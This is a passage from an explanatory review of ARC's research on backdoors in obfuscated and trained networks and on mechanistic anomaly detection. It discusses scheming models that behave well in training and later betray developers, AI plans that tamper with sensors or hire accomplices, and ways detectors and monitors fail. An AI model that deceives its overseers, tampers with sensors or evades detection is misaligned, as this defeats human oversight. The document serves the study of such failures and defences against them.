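and if someone extends this form to any number of inputs, every gate still receives each combination of values on at least one random input in eight. The function has exactly the same trigger, but no gate ever sees anything unusual. Anyone who watched the rewriting would know about the rare condition, while a reader of the result would have to rediscover it. That is easy for a formula this short and, if cryptographers are right, infeasible for a well-obfuscated circuit.

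### The key and the transcript

In the construction that defeats every efficient defender, the attacker starts from a secret key that determines all of the original function's answers. A defender who had the key would win easily by computing the original answer for the input in question and comparing it with the answer from the function they received.

ARC hopes the training transcript can serve as the key. Christiano and colleagues point out that a developer worried about deceptive alignment has access to the entire training process, which may be enough to detect the trigger despite any obfuscation. In a short talk, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) suggested examining the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor is inserted. ARC also proposed a version of the game in which the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation,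 but left its analysis to future work.

By 2026 the hope had become firmer. Winer expects that developers will be able to extract what a model learns if they do so during training, but not afterwards. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, he writes that ARC considers monitoring of training necessary for any probe that has to withstand an adversary. Cryptography supports the doubt about extraction after training, at least in the worst case, but the expectation that extraction will work during training still depends on the analogy with the key.

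That analogy is weakest on what the key provides, which is a correct answer for the defender to compare with. A training transcript contains no well-behaved copy of the final model. Early versions of the model may be honest but far less capable, and later ones may already be deceptive. The transcript contains the cause of every weight's value, but someone still has to turn those causes into something as useful as a key, which is the findability claim again.

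### What the examiner has seen

An obfuscated program also has a history, and a record of the original code and how it was scrambled explains the program. So there are four cases to compare: a trained network and an obfuscated program, each with and without a record of its history.

| | Examiner has the full record | Examiner has only the finished program |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained network** | ARC conjectures that an explainer can find the explanation for about the cost of training. Nobody has a method that does this in general. | A short explanation may exist, but ARC's claims give no reason to think that anyone can find it. |
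| **Obfuscated program** | The original code and the random choices made in scrambling it are an explanation. Repeating the scrambling confirms it. | If the obfuscation is good, nobody can feasibly recover what it hides. |

A developer and a customer could hold copies of the same weights. Under ARC's claim, only the developer, who also has the training history, would be guaranteed an explanation. The claim therefore separates cases by what the examiner has seen, and doesn't identify any property of the weights that distinguishes trained networks from obfuscated programs.

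The argument that results about obfuscation need not apply to trained networks therefore covers only developers who kept their training records. It does not reassure a regulator or customer who receives only the weights.

ARC's plan is meant for developers, so this isn't a defect in it. But the plan needs the further premise that nothing in ordinary training is hidden from someone who watches it.

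### Models whose records are missing

This premise fails most simply if nobody observed the training. Matolcsi imagined ARC finishing its method and taking it to an AI company, which replies that it no longer trains models from scratch and keeps adapting a base model from 2024. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

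If the company kept the code, the data in order and the random seed, it can repeat the training run and let the explainer observe it, which takes as much compute as training the network again. The repeat may not match the original exactly, because large runs split their arithmetic over many chips, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. If the runs diverge, the repeat produces a different network, and an explanation of that network might not fit the one the company is using.

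Watching only the later training wouldn't be enough, because ARC's plan is to update the explanation a little with each step, and an observer who arrives halfway has no explanation to update. For example, later training might teach a model when to use an ability it already had. The record of that training would show how the model learned when to use the ability, but not how the ability works. Anyone who downloads a finished model and trains it further is in the same position.

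### Behaviour copied from examples

Even a complete record of a model's training can leave out the source of a behaviour. Developers often train a new model, the student, to imitate the answers of an existing one, the teacher. The student's training record contains those answers but not how the teacher produced them. If the teacher were an obfuscated program, the student might inherit behaviour that no observer of its training could explain.

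A good reply to this worry is that a student can't efficiently learn at least one kind of hidden function from a teacher's answers. In a *pseudorandom function*, a secret key determines every output, and the outputs look random to anyone without the key. A student without the key can't learn to predict them efficiently from examples, because accurate predictions would distinguish the outputs from random ones. Rare triggers would also tend to disappear. If an obfuscated program returns 0 on every input except one in 2^128, the examples would almost certainly never include the trigger, so the student would learn to return 0.

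Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turns this reply into a theorem about poisoned data. Suppose an attacker wants a model to recognize triggers by a secret rule, and information about the rule enters training only through the labels on the examples. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, and an examiner with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that nobody can learn from examples.

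Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the examiner's 85% to 93%. The hard rule depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret number, adding the results, and dividing by 1,024. Under this rule, both sides' models were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

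The models trained on the hard rule still classified between 82% and 87% of their own training examples correctly. They had memorized many of the labels without finding the rule. In this case the training data do explain what the model does, because there is little to say about a memorized label except that it was in the data.

The theorem has limits that matter for ARC. It assumes that information about the rule doesn't enter through the random numbers used in training, direct changes to the weights, training inputs chosen using the key, or an outside service the model consults. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor for simple networks uses the random numbers, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The examiner also needs examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. Kaneko used an existing method to guess triggers from the model itself. This worked when a trigger required up to eight specific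 strings together, but with ten strings, most runs fell short of the target accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

A more basic limit is that reconstructing a rule doesn't explain it. Kaneko's examiner produces another trained network that recognizes the triggers, and this network may be just as hard to understand as the first. A student network may likewise be as hard to understand as its teacher. The theorem gives good reason to think that copying answers can't transmit a function that is impossible to learn, but it doesn't show that the functions students do learn will be easy to explain.

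### What gradient descent can learn in principle

Despite its simplicity, gradient descent can in some cases produce something like an obfuscated program, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. If some efficient algorithm can learn a type of function from examples, then a network of moderate size can learn it too, by stochastic gradient descent with one example per step. The network has to start from specially constructed weights, which make the updates imitate that algorithm. The same starting weights work for every function of that type, and the result still holds with a moderate amount of noise.

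It does not hold for noisy gradient descent that averages over the whole dataset or large batches. For example, a parity function returns whether the number of 1s among a secret set of input bits is odd. An algorithm that solves linear equations can identify the set from roughly as many examples as there are bits. Noisy gradient descent with large batches can't find it in any reasonable time, because a wrong guess about the set usually provides no information about the right one.

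*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) traces the difference to the precision of the gradients relative to the batch size. With fine enough precision, gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. When the precision is too coarse for the batch size, it can imitate only algorithms that use approximate averages over the data. Developers of large models commonly use big batches and low-precision arithmetic, and both bring training closer to this weaker case.

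These theorems alone do not count against the history claim. Suppose gradient descent imitated an algorithm that picks a random key, uses it to scramble a program, and then erases the key. The final weights could be obfuscated, but the weights at an earlier step in the training transcript would contain the key, and an explainer could copy it from there.

The history claim is weaker if someone scrambles the program before training begins. Suppose the correct answer is one bit of the scrambled program's code in half of the training examples, and the program's output on some input in the other half. This task is easy to learn, because an algorithm can collect the bits and then run the code. If the code is a million bits long, seeing every bit takes about 30 million random examples on average. Abbe and Sandon's theorem implies that stochastic gradient descent can also learn the task from a suitable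 starting point.

If that program is obfuscated, the transcript contains all of its scrambled code but neither the original code nor any trigger hidden in it. Kaneko's theorem still holds because an examiner could learn the same task, though the examiner would end up with the same scrambled code. ARC's formal principle also holds, because it allows a different explainer for every training procedure, and one of those explainers has the original code built in. But a developer who didn't write the data can't build that explainer.

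This counterexample holds only in principle. Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for practical use, as Bogdanov and colleagues note, and nobody starts training from weights built to imitate another algorithm. ARC also sets data poisoning aside. Still, the example shows that a complete transcript may leave out relevant history, such as where the data came from, as with the random numbers.

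### What a difference in the weights would require

Showing that trained weights themselves differ from obfuscated ones would require an argument about which programs gradient descent reaches. The claim about training history doesn't provide one. Christiano's step-by-step argument that explanations can be found, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, applies, if it works, to any program gradient descent reaches, readable or not.

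Abbe and Sandon offer a conjecture about the more realistic case in which training starts from random weights. They expect gradient descent to fail, even without noise, if the average squared correlation between the target function and the functions that random networks compute shrinks faster than any polynomial as the problem grows. This would rule out learning many functions, but obfuscation is a property of programs, not of the functions they compute. Read's two formulas compute the same function, but the trigger is hidden in only one of them. A theorem about which functions a network can learn would therefore not show how its weights compute them.

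There is some informal reason to expect trained networks to differ from obfuscated ones. Cryptographic programs are rigid, and Bogdanov and colleagues observe that a minor change in one can destroy its security. Training on noisy data, by contrast, makes a long series of small changes and keeps what lowers the loss. ARC thinks it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as the circuit in its impossibility proof. But it finds it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since people who try to understand them mostly fail. The result from Bogdanov and colleagues also gives reason not to rely on rigidity, because the cryptographic hardness in their networks comes from an ordinary layer of random weights that nobody designed to be secure.

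A network can be impractical to explain without being cryptographically secure. If explaining a network from its finished weights took a thousand times as much computation as training it, a cryptographer would consider the network easy to break, but no developer could explain it in practice. A useful separation would have to show that gradient descent reaches only programs that someone can explain from the weights alone, with about as much computation as training took. That would be a stronger result than the one ARC is looking for, and it would make the transcript unnecessary.

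## Detecting outputs produced for unusual reasons

A developer who had explained a network by watching its training could use that explanation to check each of the network's outputs. An output can look right even though the network produced it in the wrong way. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the attempt to flag such outputs by testing whether the usual explanation accounts for them. Christiano proposed it in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

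### The diamond in the vault

In Christiano's version of the diamond example, the owners want to choose a plan for protecting the diamond, using a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. But the model may predict the same picture for a plan that keeps the diamond safe and for one in which someone tampers with the cameras.

The method starts with cases in which the owners are sure that the diamond stayed in the vault. In the model's predictions for these cases, millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, the views from different camera angles are consistent, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. An algorithm looks for an explanation, π, of how the model's computation produces this specific pattern. If the model simulates physics, π might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. When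 the model predicts a picture of the diamond in a new case, the algorithm checks whether π also explains that picture.

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The arrangement of atoms was not stable, so π no longer explains the picture. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would be an anomaly. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here an enormous disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

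A selection explanation would fit the real diamond and the fake equally well, so Christiano wants an explanation in terms of the weights and the inputs. That explanation need not mention training, because a network with the same weights would behave the same way however they were produced. This is compatible with the history claim, which is about where an algorithm can find the explanation, not what the explanation contains.

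The explanation must also apply to single cases, because anomaly detection involves determining why the diamond appeared on camera this time. ARC's matching sampling principle is about averages, so an estimator could satisfy it by correctly predicting that the diamond appears 98% of the time. In Christiano's general statement, f(x) scores the model's output on input x, and E[f] is the average score over the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, we want to know how much of the difference f(x\*) − E[f] comes from the same causes that make f vary among the trusted cases.

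Whether an input is an anomaly in this sense depends on how the network handles it, so an ordinary input can be an anomaly and an odd one may not be. Christiano therefore hoped the method would also catch deceptive alignment. A deceptive model's answers in training vary because its beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays the same. When it starts acting against its developers, the variation comes from its strategy, even though the same parts of the model are active. If the method detected this change, the developer could shut the model down and train it on that case, though Christiano concedes that this may be too late if the stakes are high.

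### Picking out the usual reasons

In practice the diamond may appear on camera for many reasons, and the trusted set may include a few cases of tampering. Christiano's proposed algorithm allows for this with a number ε, set higher than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad cause. Any collection of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the pattern counts as "plausibly good". A new case is suspicious if some plausibly good collection fails to explain it.

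For example, suppose the diamond appeared because nobody tried to steal it in 70% of the trusted cases, because the door held in 29.9%, and because someone tampered with the cameras in 0.1%. The owners don't know which mechanisms are bad, but they set ε at 1%. The first two mechanisms explain 99.9% of the pattern, so they form a plausibly good collection without the tampering, and any new case of tampering raises the alarm. A collection without the door would explain at most 70.1%, so every plausibly good collection includes the door, and a case in which it held doesn't raise the alarm.

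The algorithm works only if the explanation divides into a moderate number of parts. If a thousand mechanisms each accounted for 0.1% of the cases, the algorithm could leave out any one of them, and every new case would look suspicious. ARC considers this kind of false alarm manageable, because the owners can lower ε by preparing the trusted set more carefully.

Christiano was more worried that the algorithm would flag harmless novelty. If nobody tried to rob the vault in any trusted case, a clever new defence is as unfamiliar as tampering, so the algorithm may flag both. He suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, the diamond's presence explains both the picture and the weight. A thief has to fake each reading separately, so the diamond doesn't explain why they agree. The algorithm would look for a plausibly good explanation that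 accounts for each reading in the new case but not for their agreement. Whether this is possible depends on how explanations split into parts, so ARC mostly set the idea aside until it had a better notion of explanation.

### Primes and numbers that pass for primes

All of this assumes that if two mechanisms can lead to the same output, some fast procedure can determine which one produced it. Christiano calls this assumption the tractability of discrimination. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines it using a test for prime numbers.

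The Fermat test takes a number n, picks a random smaller number a, and computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. With a = 2, the prime 7 passes, since 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 2. The number 15 fails, since 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves remainder 8. Primes always pass, and nearly all other numbers fail within a few tries.

The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. A number n passes for every a exactly when no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. A prime meets this condition automatically, because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. There are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers.

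Passing the test corresponds to the diamond appearing on camera. A prime corresponds to the diamond being there, and a Carmichael number corresponds to tampering. The test is almost perfect on random numbers. But an AI might search for a number that passes and has another property that is rare among primes. In an extreme case, it might look for multiples of 3 above 3 that pass. None of these are prime, so every number it finds will be a Carmichael number, starting with 561. Likewise, a planner that searches for actions that make the diamond appear on camera could end up tampering, if tampering is easier than protecting the diamond.

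Fast tests can separate primes from numbers that aren't prime. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that, for a prime n above 2, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 give 1 when squared. For example, when n = 561 and a = 2, dividing 2²⁸⁰ by n leaves 1 and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by n leaves 67. So 67 squared leaves 1, but 67 is neither 1 nor 560, which means 561 cannot be prime. A number that isn't prime passes this test for at most a quarter of the possible choices of a, so its chance of passing with 20 random choices is below one in a trillion.

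Prime testing is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that discrimination is tractable, and Christiano knew of no other. It is still an open question whether someone with only the Fermat test and an explanation of why primes pass it could automatically derive the better test, which mathematicians didn't have until the 1970s. Christiano wanted a general program that would take a model, an explanation of one mechanism and some short advice, and return a procedure for recognizing that mechanism. The advice would have to be shorter than the model and the explanation together, so that finding it would not be the harder problem.

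For some examples, very short advice is enough. The determinant of a 2 × 2 grid of numbers is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. It can be zero because of where the zeros are, as in

| | |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 |

or because two products happen to cancel, as in

| | |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 |

where 2 × 6 − 4 × 3 = 0. To tell these apart, replace every nonzero entry with a random number and calculate again. The determinant of the upper grid will still be zero, and that of the lower grid almost certainly won't. The only advice needed is which parts to randomize. Christiano thought something similar might turn the Fermat test into another modern test, called AKS, which replaces the number a with an expression a + X, but he had no procedure for it. He also allowed that primes and Carmichael numbers may not be two mechanisms in the relevant sense, since both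 pass by meeting the same condition on divisors.

With obfuscated circuits, the question again depends on training. If someone scrambles a circuit that returns 1 whenever A or B does, a person reading the scrambled circuit can't tell whether A or B produced a given 1. Christiano doesn't count this as a counterexample either, because a fast discriminator exists and takes no more bits to write down than the circuit. He argues that if gradient descent could find the scrambled circuit, it could find the key to unscrambling it just as easily. This assumption is much like the findability claim and is no better supported.

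Christiano guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the assumption is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. He reasoned that a claim about every possible circuit would be very striking, and that failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence when nobody can define "distinct mechanisms" exactly.

### When correct labels would not help

If the assumption is false and no fast procedure can tell real diamonds from faked pictures, the problem extends well beyond anomaly detection. Even a million correctly labelled examples couldn't train a network to tell them apart, because that network would itself be a fast procedure. Writing for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano concluded that we then couldn't properly speak of eliciting the model's knowledge, since in a deep sense the model doesn't know that it is tampering with the sensors. Interpretability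 would fail for the same reason, because researchers could understand every step of the computation and still have no practical way to distinguish the two cases.

This conclusion holds only if no fast procedure exists. There might be one that nobody can derive from the explanation, as was true of the better prime tests before the 1970s. In that case, a network might still learn it from labelled examples. The remaining difficulty would be getting correct labels for situations that people can't judge.

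One commenter objected that a model unable to recognize tampering merely lacks an ability that ordinary progress would supply. Christiano replied that such a model could still do harm. It could search possible actions until it found one that it predicted would look good, just as a program with only the Fermat test can search until it finds a Carmichael number. He finds this situation extremely strange, and he has fallback ideas. Developers could make sensors so robust that tampering is harder than the task itself, or at least robust enough that nobody could tamper with them by accident. But he finds it frightening to rely on a world in which the most capable systems would tamper if they could.

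### Tests on quirky language models

Experiments have used simpler methods on simpler problems. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the usual set-up, in which researchers take a network and a set of trusted inputs and try to flag outputs that the network produces by a mechanism it doesn't use on those inputs.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, built models with two known ways of answering. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two small open models, to answer correctly when the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a "Bob-like" name. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other topics. The detectors learned only from Alice-like prompts with questions from the easiest quarter.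 They were then tested on questions from the hardest quarter, with new names of both kinds.

Most of the detectors worked on activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it processes an input. A typical detector recorded the average activations on trusted prompts and how much they varied in each direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations were from that average, relative to the variation. Others estimated how much each part of the network influenced the answer. Each result is an AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random Bob-like case a higher anomaly score than a random Alice-like one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

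| Task | Mistral, average over detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average over detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection was excellent on arithmetic and uneven elsewhere, and no detector worked for every model and task. Some of the detectors' poor scores on Llama arose because, on three tasks, the model never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn the difference for population and sentiment, but the detectors still did badly on both. The population result should be read with some caution, because almost every correct answer was "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones.

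The most relevant cases are those in which the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, so the output is the same either way. When the detectors could also use unlabelled test data, the best one scored 0.93 on these cases for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama. This is encouraging, but the detector may have found only the model's internal record of which group the name belongs to, not the mechanism that produced the answer. Earlier versions of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, and adding more names lowered the scores on most tasks. This suggests that the detectors had been relying on the name, and a deceptive model might not provide such an easy cue.

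Trying many methods helped less than one might expect, because scores from different activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers. The detectors mostly succeeded where the activations for the two groups already formed separate clusters. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low.

None of these detectors uses an explanation built up during training, so the results provide little evidence about ARC's own plan. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes how ARC's plan would differ. Some directions in a network's activations affect its behavior far more than others, and an anomaly may not show up as an unusual value in any one direction. ARC hoped to find features that explain why the model performs well, such as the product of three activations, and look for unusual values of those features.

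A toy case shows why this could matter. Suppose three activations are each 1 or −1, and on trusted inputs their product is always 1. The four possible combinations, (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), occur equally often, so each activation averages zero and no two are correlated. A new input with activations (−1, −1, −1) is as far from the average as every trusted input, so a detector that measures this distance will miss it. A detector that tracks the product will catch it, because the product is −1. But building that detector requires knowing that the product matters, which is what the explanation is supposed to provide.

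### False alarms and hired accomplices

Matolcsi doubted that explanations would distinguish tampering from unfamiliar but legitimate ways of protecting the diamond. In one of his examples, a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. The diamond stays in the vault, but by means that appear nowhere in the trusted cases. He found it hard to believe that any method would treat this as the usual reason and still treat tampering as unusual. ARC's other researchers agreed that such outlandish cases would cause false alarms, but expected them to be rare. Matolcsi feared that even an unfamiliar type of drill could cause a false alarm. He admitted that the disagreement was hard to make precise because nobody had a working algorithm.

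ARC's answer by then was that tampering is fragile. If a dishonest AI does only half of its tampering, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault, whereas if an honest AI takes only half of its planned actions, the cameras will still agree, even if the diamond is gone. So one could use the predictive model to check what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan, and reject the plan if any part of it would make the cameras disagree.

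Matolcsi considers this clever and possibly useful, but he sees several gaps. A plan with 50 actions has about 10^15 subsets, though a good search might not need to try them all. If an AI hires people to tamper, the hiring is a single action, so removing actions from the plan never produces half-finished tampering. ARC replied by proposing to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, such as the fact that the accomplices will deal with the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An explanation of honest protection also relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he didn't know whether removing that fact would make the picture inconsistent.

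The method can also fail when a robber tampers with cameras. If an honest AI defends every camera, half of its plan leaves some cameras exposed. The robber can tamper with those, which makes the picture inconsistent, so the method flags the honest AI. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution.

For deceptive alignment, Matolcsi questions whether there would be anything unusual to detect. A scheming model behaves well in training because that helps it gain power, and later betrays its developers for the same broad reason. Christiano hoped that a more detailed description would show a change in the source of variation in the model's answers. Matolcsi agrees that such a change might exist but doesn't see why it must, especially if the model was already committing small acts of sabotage in training. ARC has a partial answer to the worry about false alarms in this case. Christiano's original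 proposal aims to catch a betrayal, not to approve new plans automatically, so it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. That works only if unfamiliar situations are rare enough for people to examine.

ARC often studied an easier version of the problem, in which a slow, trusted model solves the same tasks as a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is any case where their answers differ, and a detector must flag these cases without running the slow model. The definition is clear, but Matolcsi doubts that it makes the detector much easier to build. In chess, for example, the trusted model could be an exhaustive search through every possible continuation, and the fast model could be a neural network. They might usually choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

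### Attempts at a precise statement

Alek Westover has tried to turn the idea into a mathematical claim that someone could prove or refute. One assumption he examines is that a simple explanation of a model's normal behaviour will fail to explain its bad behaviour. The explanation has to be simple because a longer one could cover both. But "it normally acts normally" is simpler and less accurate than an explanation that includes rare bad behaviour, and nobody has said how to trade simplicity against accuracy.

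A false explanation can also score too well. In an example from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, a model plays a game with easy and hard rounds. It guesses in easy rounds and abstains in hard ones, where a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 20, and abstaining scores 0. Suppose someone hypothesizes, falsely, that the model always answers hard rounds correctly. One test replaces each input with another that should lead to the same answer if the hypothesis is true. If half of the replacements for hard rounds are easy rounds in which the model guessed right, the model appears to earn 5 points per hard round instead of 0, because the test counts correct guesses from easy rounds as answers to hard ones. Westover suggests training the network with the help of the proposed explanation, and rejecting the explanation if the network's performance improves suspiciously.

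Westover's most definite conjecture concerns ARC's backdoor detection game. Each function in a class of functions that return 0 or 1 has a blacklist of inputs on which the defender will raise the alarm. If two functions in the class differ on only a few inputs, each input on which they differ must be on the blacklist of at least one of them. Westover calls a function's answer on an input unpopular if most of the functions close to it give the opposite answer.

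The defence is impossible if a function has too many unpopular answers. Suppose each blacklist may cover 1% of inputs, and some function has unpopular answers on more than 3%. After it blacklists 1%, more than 2% remain, and on each of these at least half of the nearby functions disagree with it. Some nearby function must therefore disagree with it on remaining inputs that make up more than 1% of the total, too many for that nearby function's own blacklist to cover. Westover tentatively conjectures that a function shouldn't have to blacklist much more than its unpopular answers.

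Westover also found a small example that counts against the simplest reading of the conjecture. Four functions have twelve possible inputs and all return 0 on the last six. On the first six they return 011011, 001110, 100100 and 110001. Each function differs from two of the others on exactly three inputs. If functions that differ on three inputs count as close, and each function's own answer counts towards that answer's popularity, no answer is unpopular. Yet the functions must still blacklist three inputs each on average. Westover didn't draw much from the example, and a useful conjecture would have to exclude such cases or measure popularity differently. Even a proof would leave a large gap, because the conjecture is about which answers functions give, whereas the diamond example depends on how a network arrives at an answer that looks normal.

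The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly set anomaly detection aside for now while it tries to explain why models have low loss. Winer's 2026 account of ARC's research lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan. He thinks it would fix both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. But he writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it", and that he can't begin to say how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help developers reward the causes of good observations instead of the observations themselves. He writes that ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the bottleneck.

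## How far trained networks have been explained so far

How far researchers have got towards finding explanations depends partly on what counts as a complete one. The Alignment Research Center proposes a test called *surprise accounting*. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a coin toss coming out as someone predicted:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

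The first term counts the details of the network that had to be exactly as they are for the explanation to hold. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would still seem to someone who knew the explanation. Adding detail to an explanation improves it only if the second term falls by more than the first rises.

### A circuit that always returns TRUE

ARC's example is a circuit with eight inputs and two halves of the same shape. Each half combines all eight inputs through seven gates, each either AND or OR, with NOT gates on some of the connections, and a final gate joins the halves. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits.

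| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate returns TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so knowing that the last gate is an OR makes each TRUE less surprising. The pattern of NOT gates makes the halves tend to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. But stating this pattern takes 15 more bits, one for each pair of matching connections, so the total barely falls. The pattern of AND and OR gates completes the explanation, because one half always returns the opposite of the other, and an OR of opposites is always TRUE.

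A better explanation probably couldn't bring the total below 23 bits, because of how the circuit was made. Its designer chose one half at random, then copied and negated it. That fixed 23 yes-or-no choices, so a random circuit of this shape would have the same structure about once in 8 million (2^23). Under ARC's rule, there is no reason to expect a better explanation when the total surprise matches the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. By the same standard, a list of memorized facts explains a network well enough if no other explanation has a lower total.

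The amount of optimization is harder to measure for a trained network than for a random search. A random search that keeps the best of a million candidates supplies about 20 bits of optimization, but ARC has no such formula for gradient descent. It has only an upper limit, the number of bits used to store the weights. For 432 weights at 32 bits each, that limit is 13,824 bits, and training may have supplied far fewer. So the training history matters even for judging whether an explanation is complete, which is part of why ARC fits explanations in parallel with training.

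ARC now mostly uses the easier test of comparing mechanistic estimates with sampling.

### Random cuts through a ball

ARC has made most of its progress on random problems, the base case of its plan. One of the first was to estimate the size of an intersection of half-spaces, meaning the share of a ball left after repeatedly cutting it through its centre in a random direction and keeping one side. In two or three dimensions this share is easy to calculate. Two cuts leave a quarter of the ball if their directions are at right angles, and a third if they are 60 degrees apart. With many cuts in many dimensions, there are too many angles to account for exactly.

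ARC's algorithm builds a formula that is roughly 1 for points inside all the cuts and 0 elsewhere. After adding each cut, it replaces the formula with its best low-degree polynomial approximation. At the end, it calculates the polynomial's exact average. The compute budget sets the degree, which is 2 in 100 dimensions with a budget equal to 10,000 samples.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that the method roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors. A version of it does the same for counting the solutions of random logic puzzles. It does worse relative to sampling when estimating the permanents of random grids of 0s and 1s. A permanent is like a determinant without the minus signs. The method needs enough symmetry in the problem to make each simplification fast.

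### Cumulant propagation

The most developed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which every neuron applies an activation function to a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. The task is to estimate the average of each output for one particular network with random weights, over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

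The method tracks *cumulants*, numbers that summarize a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which describe how much values vary and how far they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly. Every input has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
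2. Pass them through a layer of weights. The cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from the cumulants of its parts.
3. Pass them through the activation function, after replacing it with a short series of polynomials suited to bell curves. This gives approximate cumulants for the neurons' outputs. Drop any above a chosen order, K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then apply the last layer of weights and return the averages.

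Dropping the higher orders works in wide networks because the sum of many weakly related values has a nearly bell-shaped distribution. Wu and colleagues find that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

The plain version of step 3 has a flaw, though. Suppose the values entering two neurons have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The covariance of the two outputs is then a series that begins

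ρ/4 + ρ²/4π + ...

At a width of 256, a typical correlation is about 1/16, and the first term alone is accurate to within about 2%. But for a neuron's own variance, ρ = 1, and the first term gives 0.25 when the true value is about 0.34. Making the network wider doesn't reduce this error. The algorithm therefore handles separately, and more precisely, any cumulant in which the same neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, the algorithm's error stopped shrinking with width.

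For a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method provably reaches a mean squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε², whereas sampling takes n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and targets of about 1/n² or smaller. It doesn't cover the constant factors, which could cancel the advantage at realistic widths. In tests on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the method needed around 1,000 times less computation than sampling for the same error with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight, it began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the current code is often slower than sampling.

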